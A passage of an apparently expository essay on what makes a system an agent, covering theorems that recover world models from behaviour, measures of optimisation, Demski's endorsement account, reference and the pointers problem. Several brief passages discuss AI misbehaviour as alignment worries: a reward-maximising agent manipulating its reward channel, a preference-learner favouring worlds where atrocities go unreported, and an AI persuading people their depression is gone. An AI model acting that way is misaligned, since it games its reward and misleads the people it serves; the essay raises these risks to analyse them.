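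This comes much closer to an internal representation, because $m$ is a state inside the regulator and the regulator's choices depend on it. Without the last condition, an analyst could still calculate the probabilities from $m$, but $m$ might just be a recording of the original observation. One reader of Wentworth's post concluded that neural networks trained on complex tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments. That goes further than the proof, since real networks aren't optimal and may have room to store more than they need.

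### Regulators with simple or trivial models

Researchers in artificial life have built many robots that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues account for these with the theorem mentioned in the first section, which doesn't require a regulator to be optimal or simple. The observer picks a set $K$ of good combined states that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. When the system is in state $x$, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that $K$ pairs with $x$:

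$$\psi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in K\}.$$

Suppose that a room's temperature, measured in whole degrees, rises by one degree a minute when the heater is on and falls by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater on at 20 °C or below, switches it off at 24 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the heater starts on with the room between 20 and 23 °C, or off with the room between 21 and 24 °C, the room will always be in the first range when the heater is on and in the second when it is off. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24 °C.

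The thermostat updates these beliefs acceptably, because Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information but not to draw conclusions its evidence doesn't support. When the heater is on, the thermostat should expect a temperature between 21 and 24 °C a minute later. If it then reads 24 °C or above, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 24 °C. The thermostat switches off, which expresses a vaguer belief.

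The observer could also have chosen a larger set, with the heater on between 19 and 24 °C or off between 20 and 25 °C. The thermostat never leaves this set either, so the same device, with the same goal of keeping the room between 19 and 25 °C, can have different beliefs.

Virgo and colleagues compare a doorstop with a detective. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can only attribute one unchanging belief to it. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that change with the evidence. The theorem applies to both, but Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial. This answers the apparent counterexamples, but it also means that good regulation by itself doesn't imply a nontrivial model. They leave open how to measure the difference between the doorstop and the detective.

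### Recovering a causal model from decisions

A stricter behavioural standard can exclude the doorstop. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start from the causal idea that an agent would adapt if it knew its actions had different consequences. They consider a system that adapts without retraining, given only a description of what has changed. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and the expected utility it achieves.

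"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if a system's regret is at most $\delta$ after each of a large set of changes to its environment, an analyst can use its decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. For small $\delta$, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$. The model may omit weak causal links, but it doesn't include false ones. If $\delta$ is zero, the model is exact.

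The changes include fixing a variable at some value, altering its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, and applying a random mixture of such changes. To find an unknown probability, the analyst varies the proportions of a mixture until the system's decision switches. At that point two options have the same expected utility, which gives an equation for the probability.

Suppose a doctor decides whether to give patients a drug. The drug is worth 6 to a patient with inflammation and, because of side effects, −2 to a patient without it. Withholding the drug is worth 0. An analyst wants to know $r$, the probability that a patient has inflammation after someone has cured the patient's infection. For such patients, the drug's expected value is $6r-2(1-r)=8r-2$.

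The analyst tells the doctor that a fraction $q$ of the patients have had this cure, and that all the others have inflammation. The drug's expected value for a patient picked at random is then

$$q(8r-2)+6(1-q).$$

The doctor gives the drug as long as this expression is positive. If the doctor stops when $q$ reaches 5/6, the expression is zero at $q=5/6$, so $8r-2=-1.2$ and $r=0.1$.

Suppose the same method gives a probability of 0.7 for patients who have the infection. The two probabilities differ, so the infection causes inflammation. If the overall rate of inflammation is 0.4, half the patients must have the infection, because $0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.1=0.4$. The analyst now has the whole model without having observed either condition in any patient. The general proof works similarly, starting with the variables that directly affect utility and working back to more distant causes.

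A doctor who tolerates a regret of 0.3 might switch anywhere between $q=0.79$ and $q=0.875$, so the analyst's estimate of $r$ could be from 0.05 to 0.14. Halving the doctor's tolerance roughly halves that range.

The analyst has to know the relevant variables and the utility function in advance. The theorem also assumes that the decision doesn't influence the environment in ways that affect utility. This assumption holds for most classification tasks but excludes tasks such as steering a robot, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

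Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the method found the correct causal structure about 90% of the time. But they used simulated agents constructed to satisfy the regret bound. The experiment shows that an analyst can extract a model from such agents, but it did not test whether training produces them.

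The theorem applies to systems that make nearly optimal decisions as soon as they learn of any change in the set. A definition of agency that requires this therefore implies that agents have a causal model, in the sense that an analyst could reconstruct it. Requiring only that a system adapt gradually is too weak to imply this. For example, the mouse that repeats a choice after finding cheese and otherwise switches sides does adjust to a new environment, but it learns about the change from new trials and still chooses badly much of the time.

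### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term "world model" is ambiguous. It can refer to a video generator or a learned simulator. Richens and colleagues use it for anything that approximates the probability that an action leads from one state to another, for every action and every pair of states.

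Their agent is a policy that receives a goal as an input. The goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another, and its probabilities don't change. An analyst can then use the policy to calculate, for each probability $p$, an estimate $\hat p$ that satisfies

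$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an action has its intended effect with probability 0.75, and the agent handles goals of depth 51 with $\delta=0.1$, the error in the estimate of that probability is at most 0.09. The bound is the same for an agent with $\delta=0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, if it handles goals of depth 451. The bound is less informative about rare events. With depth 51 and $\delta=0.1$, the maximum error for an event of probability 0.01 is 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may be unable to distinguish the event from one that never happens.

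The analyst obtains the estimates by asking the agent to choose between incompatible goals. Suppose a mouse on ice slips a quarter of the time. The analyst asks it to try going right 50 times and to aim either to slip at most $k$ times or to slip more than $k$ times. The mouse indicates its choice by its first move. The best choice is "at most $k$" when $k$ is 12 or more, and "more than $k$" when $k$ is 11 or less. If the mouse switches its choice at $k = 12$, the analyst estimates a slip rate of about 12 in 50, or 0.24.

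Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents with more training data could handle longer sequences of sub-goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as the theorem would suggest. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but a low average failure rate was enough for the error to fall this way, at least in this small environment.

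Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about what happens immediately after its first action, the analyst cannot infer any limits on the individual probabilities from its policy. If the mouse goes right when asked to reach the right-hand square on its next move, the analyst learns only that going right is at least as likely to work as going left. Both probabilities could be close to 0, or both close to 1.

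Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose two features of the environment always change together. To plan for any goal, an agent only needs to know how the pair changes after each action. If someone intervenes on one feature, the agent also has to know whether that feature affects the other.

The theorem about goals doesn't apply to the thermostat or the chess network, because neither takes different goals as inputs. A language model that acts through tools does take different goals, but it usually can't observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to such environments and shows that less general agents already contain enough information for an analyst to compute a world model.

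### Whether the system uses the model

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. "Encodes" here means that someone could calculate the model from the policy, just as one can calculate a town's latitude from a table of its sunrise times, although no entry represents the latitude.

A stored table of good actions for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem. Such a table would usually be too large to exist, like the language model that looks up every answer. This is a good reason to look for an internal model in a real system, but it depends on storage limits that are not part of the theorem. Wentworth's result includes such a limit but applies only to optimal regulators.

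The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations, because a robot can use the world as its own model. Richens and colleagues think their theorem removes a major reason for building agents without models, since such agents have to learn a model anyway to handle long sequences of sub-goals. This is a strong objection to leaving out models to avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works, but a weaker one to Brooks's claim about explicit representations, because the theorem allows the information to be spread across the policy in a form that no part of the agent reads.

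Richens and colleagues say their method has advantages over examining a network's activations. It works even if a company keeps the weights private, and the same algorithm works for any agent that meets the conditions. A probe may supply part of the model that it seems to find. They also warn that experiments on activations risk circular reasoning, because researchers who expect an agent to respond competently to an altered model may already be assuming that it has a model.

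The warning is fair if researchers merely assume the competent response, but they can test for it, and the result can be negative. Altering Othello-GPT's activations changed its moves as expected, whereas altering one layer at a time in the grid experiment changed nothing. Such experiments can show whether a particular internal state guides behaviour, which an algorithm that consults only the policy can't.

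### What the recovered model is about

In both world-model theorems, the analyst supplies the meanings. In the medical example, the analyst already has the concepts of infection and inflammation and uses them to tell the doctor what has changed. In the theorem about goals, the analyst treats a particular input as the instruction to reach a particular state.

The ambiguity between Othello and the card game therefore arises here too. If a second environment sent the agent the same signals with the same probabilities, the algorithm would return the same numbers for it. Virgo and colleagues similarly note that their theorem applies to any environment the system could regulate, including those it has never been in.

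Older theorems, such as one by the statistician Leonard Savage, show how to assign beliefs and utilities to anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of rationality, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. Richens and colleagues instead measure success in the real environment, so the model they recover has to be approximately true. They acknowledge that this method can underestimate what an agent knows if it plans badly, and that a probe might detect that knowledge.

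Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that allows for mistaken agents. If an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. But they say that this amounts to assuming that the agent has a world model. For example, a mouse that badly misjudged how often it slips might fail too often to meet the original condition. To recover its mistaken estimate, an analyst would first have to assume that the mouse had one.

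## Whether an account of reference must come first

An analyst who says that a mouse has misjudged how often it slips is treating some state of the mouse as being about slipping. Questions like this have come up under almost every definition of agency, so it is tempting to conclude that researchers should settle what internal states refer to before they define agency at all. One can reconstruct the argument for this order as follows:

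1. An agent pursues goals.
2. To pursue a goal, a system must have a state that specifies it.
3. A state specifies a goal only by referring to the outcomes that would satisfy it.
4. A definition that uses reference needs an account of reference that doesn't itself use agency.
5. A definition of agency therefore needs a prior account of reference.

If the argument is sound, tests for agency in AI systems are premature, because no theory of reference is widely accepted.

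The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all the premises are true. Every mammal has a backbone, but a biologist can define mammals by their milk without first explaining what a backbone is. Similarly, a definition could pick out exactly the systems whose states refer to outcomes without mentioning reference. Virgo and colleagues do something like this when they define good regulation without mentioning representation, then prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs. The argument also needs the premise that a definition must state what agency consists in. Many philosophers would insist on this, but someone who only wants to find the agents on a company's computers would not.

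### Goals and the states that specify them

Most definitions describe agents as pursuing goals. A typical one, in de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), covers any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Barzegar and colleagues are an exception, requiring only that an agent model its surroundings. Such a broad definition doesn't help much in working out where a drone is going, and it still needs an account of reference.

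It is much easier to reject the claim that a system with a goal must have a state that specifies the goal. Dennett rejects it directly, since he thinks a system can follow a good rule without representing it. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent although no part of it specifies a target sugar level. The tree in Flint's example grows back to a certain size, although no small part of it stores that size.

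A defender of the argument can reply that behaviour alone fits too many goals, as McGregor and colleagues proved, so something inside the system has to determine which goal it has. But Kosoy, like Orseau and colleagues, narrows down the goals by penalising complicated ones. Neither approach requires an internal goal state. Their results depend on the observer's choices, as the results of looking inside a system often do.

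The theorems about world models don't help the defender much. In Richens and Everitt's result, the analyst must already know the utility function and learns nothing about whether or how the system stores its goal.

The premise is more plausible for systems whose goals can change. If a coding agent does different things to the same files depending on its task, something in the system must differ between the two cases, even if only the text of the prompt. A robot that always looks for fallen cylinders needs no such state, because its whole construction can be suited to that one goal. So the premise seems true of many AI systems that people now worry about, but false as a general condition on agency.

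### Goals about a system's own inputs

A state might also specify a goal without referring to anything outside the system. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive through its reward channel. De Blanc points out that this goal stays well defined whatever the agent comes to believe about the world, because the set of possible inputs never changes.

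He still finds the approach unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. This is a good reason not to build such agents, but it doesn't show that they aren't agents.

AIXI's goal still refers to something, a signal, but this kind of reference is much easier to explain. A frog's visual signal may be about flies or about small dark moving things, which are not always flies. AIXI's goal is about the numbers it receives, so if someone tampers with the channel and sends high numbers, its goal is still met. The claim that goals need reference is therefore strongest for goals about the outside world, which include most of the goals people have and most of those they would want a machine to have.

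### Circular definitions

The remaining premise rules out circular explanations. If a definition of agency relies on reference, and the account of reference relies on the concept of agency, neither seems to explain anything. Davidson's and Lewis's theories of content appear to have this fault, because they start from a rational agent.

Some circular definitions are acceptable, however. The equations $x+y=10$ and $x-y=2$ each contain both unknowns, but we can solve them without knowing either value first. Together they have one solution, $x=6$ and $y=4$, whereas the first equation alone has infinitely many. Researchers can likewise define agency and reference together, provided that their account constrains the two tightly enough.

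Abram Demski has made the fullest attempt at this. In his view, a symbol means whatever some process optimised it to correspond to. A map and a town carry the same amount of information about each other, but the map is about the town because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the town. Demski accepts the odd consequence that a liar's words don't get their meaning from the liar's choice of them. A poor man who says "I am very wealthy" chooses his words for their effect on the listener, and their meaning comes from the wider community of speakers, who correct mistakes, write dictionaries and discourage lying.

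This makes meaning depend on optimisation, so in 2023 Demski looked for a definition of optimisation and agency to go with it.

### Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation

He began with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to write about the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimising. The optimisation power behind an outcome $x$, in bits, is

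$$\log_2\frac{1}{\Pr[\,y\succeq x\,]},$$

where $y$ is an outcome drawn at random from the baseline and $y\succeq x$ means that $y$ is at least as good as $x$.

Suppose a friend drives to the airport through ten junctions, with three possible turns at each, and only one of the $3^{10}=59{,}049$ sequences of turns gets there on time. Arriving on time takes about 15.8 bits of optimisation. If 100 sequences were fast enough, it would take only 9.2 bits. Kosoy later used the same kind of quantity to score a system's policy.

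An observer could invent a preference ordering to fit any outcome. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and one could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and used 30 bits of optimisation to get it. Yudkowsky therefore requires that stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the whole description of events. There must also be no better description that leaves optimisation out. If a coin always lands heads, for example, we can describe its behaviour fully without attributing a preference to it.

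One commenter compared the measure to a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance. Chance would produce 10 bits of apparent optimisation only once in 1,024 tries. But if any optimiser that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one. An observer therefore can't use the measure to establish that an optimiser is present without some idea of what an optimiser would have done.

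Demski's own objection is about the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, describes the baseline as one's beliefs about the outcome if one doesn't act or takes some default action. In the example of the drive to the airport, the baseline is that the friend turns at random. The passenger's actual beliefs don't provide this baseline, because the passenger trusts the friend and so expects to arrive on time whichever way the friend turns at the next junction. To get the baseline, the passenger has to forget that the friend is competent while remembering everything about the roads.

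An algorithm that did this would have to know which part of the world to forget, so it would already need a way to detect agents. Demski concludes that the measure is a useful check on an agent already found, but not a way to find one. A commenter replied that people do this easily. For example, someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and sees rows of suburban houses knows at once that the view isn't due to chance. Demski agreed that it is often clear what to forget, but doubted that anyone could state a satisfying general rule that didn't rely on an agent detector.

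### Endorsement

Demski's alternative lets the observer keep all of their beliefs. He begins with what it means for one person, Alice, to treat something as another person's belief. Alice endorses Bob's belief about $X$ if she would adopt it on learning what it was:

$$P_1(X\mid\text{“}P_2(X)=p\text{”})=p.$$

$P_1$ gives Alice's probabilities and $P_2$ gives Bob's. In Demski's example, both think that a coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and then Bob looks at it. Suppose that the light is poor and Bob sees the right side only 90% of the time. He knows this, so if the coin looks like heads, he believes with probability 0.9 that it is heads. For Alice,

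$$P_1(\text{heads}\mid\text{“}P_2(\text{heads})=0.9\text{”})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9,$$

so she endorses his belief. If Bob were overconfident and jumped to 0.99, Alice would still move only to 0.9, and she wouldn't endorse it. She doesn't have to think that Bob is always right. It is enough that he knows more than she does and doesn't overstate it.

Decisions need a separate condition, because averages can mislead. If the prize is behind one of three doors and Bob's expected value for its number is 2, he may favour the middle door or have no idea at all. Demski therefore compares choices:

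$$C_1^{U,P_1}\big(A\mid\text{“}C_2^{U,P_2}(A)=a\text{”}\big)=a.$$

$A$ is the set of options, and $U$ is the utility function that Alice attributes to Bob. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the methods by which Alice and Bob choose an option, given a goal and some beliefs. The condition holds if Alice would also choose $a$, supposing that she were pursuing $U$ and learned that Bob had chosen $a$. Demski calls this control endorsement, and when it holds, Alice sees Bob as an agent that pursues $U$.

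In an earlier version, Alice always found the best option. Demski changed this because it gave her unlimited computing power. She would already know the best move in any chess position, so she would learn nothing from a grandmaster.

A mouse provides a simple test. Suppose it can smell cheese, and goes to the correct side of its cage 80% of the time. An observer who thinks that the cheese is equally likely to be on either side would follow the mouse, so for this observer the mouse is an agent that seeks cheese. Another observer is already 90% sure that the cheese is on the left. If the mouse goes right, the probability that the cheese is on the left falls to

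$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx0.69.$$

This observer still goes left, and so doesn't see the mouse as an agent.

### Weak agents and inconsistent rankings

That result is hard to accept because the mouse is the same in both cases. One commenter asked Demski whether Alice would fail to recognise any chess player weaker than herself as an agent. Another pointed out that children are clearly agents, even to an adult who does everything better.

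Demski replied that children surprise him often enough in pursuing their goals to count as agents under his definition. For cases where this isn't true, he suggests judging from the standpoint of an observer with less time, memory or data. In the mouse example, that observer could be anyone less than 80% sure of where the cheese is. A reader added that the range of options also matters. An adult picks up a toy more reliably than a toddler does, but an adult who had to choose the toddler's joint angles, or the timing of each nerve signal, would benefit from copying the toddler.

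These repairs work, but they make the verdict depend on which observer one imagines, and an ignorant enough observer may endorse almost anything. Suppose an observer thinks the cheese is probably on the right, and regards a rock lying on the right as having "chosen" that side. The rock was always going to be there, so learning of its choice gives the observer no reason to change their mind. They go right, so the condition holds and the definition counts the rock as an agent that seeks cheese.

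Demski ranks systems by how much an observer trusts them. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol after learning what Bob chose, but not the other way round. An observer who is 60% sure that the cheese is on the right will go left if the mouse does, despite the rock, so the mouse ranks above the rock.

He expected the ranking to be transitive but hadn't checked, and a commenter found a counterexample. In it, Alice has to guess how a hidden coin landed, and three people can each call heads or tails. Yara has looked at the coin and calls it correctly three times out of four. Zoe has also looked and is right 99 times out of 100. Xavier calls heads if Zoe is wrong and tails if she is right.

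| Whose calls Alice hears | What she does |
|---|---|
| Xavier and Yara | Follows Yara, because Xavier's call alone tells her nothing about the coin |
| Yara and Zoe | Follows Zoe, who is right in about 97% of their disagreements |
| Xavier and Zoe | Follows Zoe if Xavier calls tails, and does the opposite if he calls heads |

Yara therefore ranks above Xavier, and Zoe ranks above Yara, but Zoe doesn't rank above Xavier. Demski wondered whether a different measure could restore transitivity. The commenter suspected that similar examples would exist whenever one expert can convey information about another, and thought that requiring the experts to be independent would be too strict. So even for a single observer, endorsement doesn't yet rank systems on a single scale of agency.

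### What endorsement takes for granted

The quotation marks in Demski's equations stand for a translation. Bob's brain is just another part of Alice's world, and its states are values of some variable, like the position of a needle on a dial. To use the equation, Alice has to read one of those states as a 0.9 probability that the coin landed heads. Demski acknowledges this extra step, and when a commenter called it "kind of the hard part", he agreed that the account needs some translation from Bob's probabilities to events in Alice's world.

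If every translation were allowed, wet pavements would have beliefs. Suppose it has rained on 90% of the occasions when Alice finds the pavement wet. If she reads "wet" as a 0.9 probability of rain, she endorses the pavement's belief. If there were clouds on 95% of those occasions, she could equally read "wet" as a 0.95 probability that there were clouds, and she would endorse that too. So endorsement alone doesn't separate believers from mere indicators, nor does it determine what a belief is about, which is the same problem as with the frog and the fly.

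Demski would add that a state means $X$ only if something optimised it to be accurate about $X$, and nothing optimised the pavement that way. In terms of endorsement, Alice would have to see the state as a choice that aims at a high score for accuracy about $X$. But this presupposes the difference between a real choice of this kind and a lucky correlation, which the account was meant to explain.

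Demski also takes the notion of belief from other theories for now, and he treats Alice's beliefs as given. He hopes eventually to prove a theorem that derives beliefs from the account itself, so that it would describe one agent thinking about another of the same kind. Until then, the definition identifies agents only from the standpoint of someone who is already an agent, and Barandiaran and colleagues objected to this kind of dependence on an observer.

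A commenter made the related point that one can predict that a mountain will erode without knowing the chemistry of its rocks, much as one can predict that a friend will reach the airport without knowing the route. But nobody supposes that the mountain assigns probabilities to anything. The commenter thought that Demski was describing how to endorse an optimiser that one already takes to have beliefs and choose actions. This seems right about the theory as it stands. It explains how an observer with beliefs could come to trust a system's beliefs and choices, but leaves open what gives the observer or the system beliefs.

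### Two ways out of the circle

An account of reference can avoid the circle by relying on optimisation that involves no agent. If a concept refers to whatever someone optimised it to refer to, an analyst may have to study that person's concepts and goals, then those of whoever shaped them, and so on. The chain can end in a process without a mind, such as natural selection or, for a neural network, training, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the network's errors and requires no beliefs. A researcher could use training to explain what the network's states refer to, and then define an agent as a system whose states refer to outcomes and bring them about.

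On this approach an account of reference does come first, so the priority argument is correct but isn't a serious problem. But training rewards a network for good outputs, not for accurate internal states. Demski expects accuracy to be a common sub-goal because accurate information is useful for so many other things. However, it isn't always the most useful thing. A chess network might win more games with a feature that exaggerated threats to the king than with an accurate one, and it would then be unclear what training had optimised the feature to correspond to. An account based on history also has to deny that Swampman has thoughts.

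An account of reference could instead be based on what currently keeps a state in line with the world. When a laptop's battery indicator shows 84%, that figure depends on a number in a program, a calculation by the battery's electronics, and the charge in the battery. Parts of the system compensate for noise and sensor drift. These corrections all serve to keep the figure close to the actual charge, which is a good reason to say that the figure refers to the charge. Such corrections can also exist in living things, without anyone having intended them.

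The other option is to infer a system's beliefs, its goals and what they refer to together, as Davidson's interpreter does. Yudkowsky outlines a version for an observer who suspects that a mind is at work but doesn't know what it wants. The observer uses part of the evidence to infer the mind's preferences and part to infer its power, then predicts what will happen next. The improvement in prediction has to outweigh the added complexity of assuming a mind.

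This approach rejects the premise about circularity, but its weakness is that it has too few constraints to settle on one interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behavior can fit opposite goals, so an interpreter needs further assumptions to choose between them. Experiments that change a network's activations add constraints that Davidson didn't have, but the interpreter still needs such assumptions.

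The two approaches will often agree about a trained network, because its states usually still do what training shaped them to do. They can disagree about a device put to a new use, such as Dennett's thermostat after someone attaches it to a water tank. Its design still connects its state with the temperature of a room, while an interpreter would say that the state is now about the water. The interpreter's answer seems better for predicting what the device will do next.

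### Whether a system is an agent and what its goals are about

Much of the priority argument's appeal comes from conflating the question of whether a system is an agent with the question of what its goals are about. An observer can be confident of the answer to the first without knowing the answer to the second.

Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices can give this result. Suppose that two balloons, not one, lie ahead of the triangle in the staircase corridor, and each of its ten steps is the only best one for both. The agent mixture then gives the path a probability of at least

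$$2\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac1{11}\approx0.045,$$

against 0.000014 for the crudest device model. The probability that the triangle is an agent comes to 0.9997, but each of the two balloons is as likely as the other to be its goal.

An experimenter can settle this case without a theory of reference by moving one of the balloons. This works because the experimenter can list the possible goals in terms of objects they already know how to identify. Such experiments help less when a system divides the world into objects differently from the people studying it, or when the way it divides the world changes.

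### Ontological crises

de Blanc calls the second situation an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of states and objects in a system's model of the world. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a certain region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace its model with a quantum one, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and perhaps don't appear at all. The new model may predict everything better, but the old goal no longer assigns a value to any of its states.

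His remedy is a translation $\phi$ that gives, for each state $s$ of the new model, a probability for each state $s'$ of the old one. The agent values a new state by the old states it translates into:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s').$$

To find $\phi$, a program looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's states and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

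de Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs of the program was as follows.

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
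| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent therefore gives the new right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other place 0, as most people would expect. If it had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end, the fourth place would get a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. This is less obviously correct. The agent might have wanted to be next to the right-hand end, in which case the middle place should get 0, or it might have wanted to be a certain distance from the left-hand end. In the old corridor, the same place satisfied both goals.

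The method uses only the structure of the two models, and de Blanc describes it as ad hoc and too slow for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. The two right-hand ends match because the same sensor signal marks both. So the translation extends a correspondence that already exists at the agent's inputs and outputs, but doesn't explain why either model is about a real corridor.

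A behavioural definition can classify the system as an agent before the discovery, when it reliably walked to the right-hand end, but we can't predict from this where it will stand afterwards. Dennett could say that its goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour in both periods. That works for someone who can wait and watch, but a designer has to write the goal before switching the system on, with no later behaviour to consult. The designer therefore needs to know what the goal should refer to under a model that nobody has yet seen.

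### The pointers problem

Work that assumes agency from the start shows most clearly that what an agent's goals are about is a separate question from whether it is an agent. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a person as a textbook agent who has a causal model of the world and a utility function, and who always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Under these assumptions the person is certainly an agent, but it is still unclear what their goals are about.

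The difficulty comes from latent variables, which an agent infers instead of observing. People's eyes receive light, but people care about trees, cars and other people, and about whether a smiling person is really happy. They care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily somewhere, even though they may never find out. But a latent variable exists in the person's model and may match nothing in the world. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and not just want to believe that they are, although ghosts don't exist.

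Wentworth therefore asks which features of the world, or of another system's model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and what "correspond" means. A wrong answer could have terrible results. Suppose an AI system learns what people want by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but don't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The system may then learn to prefer worlds in which genocides go unreported.

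Watching the person's choices wouldn't remove the problem, even though the person is perfectly rational. Suppose that the utility function is

$$u=f(X)+g(Y),$$

where $X$ is the happiness of the person's neighbours and $Y$ is that of strangers whom nothing they do will ever affect. Every option leaves the expected value of $g(Y)$ the same, so the person makes the same choices whatever $g$ is. They may care deeply about the strangers or wish them harm, and no record of their behaviour would show which. One could reply that a difference which never affects a choice doesn't matter. It matters as soon as the person gets a helper that can reach the strangers.

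A helper also faces a dilemma about which model to use, because using the person's model means repeating the person's mistakes, while a better model may lack the variables that the person cares about. Demski gives the example of depression, which people tend to think of as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system might model all of these problems accurately but have no variable for depression. It could then easily make the mistake of trying to convince people that their depression had gone.

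Endorsement is useful here even if it doesn't define agency. A patient can come to believe that a very good psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. Demski suggests that an AI system should likewise pursue people's goals using models that, by those people's own standards, track what they care about more accurately than they can. People then decide what counts as tracking depression, and the system doesn't need to share their concept of it.

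Other researchers are trying to prove when two systems must have matching concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain those observations with different latent variables. They give conditions under which one agent can be sure that its latent variables are a function of the other's, and this guarantee is robust to small errors in the conditions. Sam Eisenstat's theory, which Demski introduces in *Condensation* (2025), has similar aims. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the work on natural latents for having too few concrete examples and for being too vague about how the mathematics applies to them.

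In *condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski notes that both theories assume a correspondence between the agents for just a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and try to derive shared abstract concepts from it. De Blanc's translation needed the same kind of starting point. If the theories succeed, an account of reference would only have to explain what a system's inputs are about. What its concepts refer to would follow from that, at least for concepts that pick out real regularities. The concept of a tree is a good candidate, because anyone who notices the pattern that trees share can better predict what other trees will be like.

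Ghosts will have no match under any theorem of this kind. This matters little to someone who only lights incense for them. But Demski imagines a person whose reasons for honesty, hard work and not killing relatives all concern the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts. If this person learned there are no ghosts, they would have to work out what to value instead, and they might not trust their own first reaction. A helper that wanted to know what the person's old goals had been about might find there was no answer yet.
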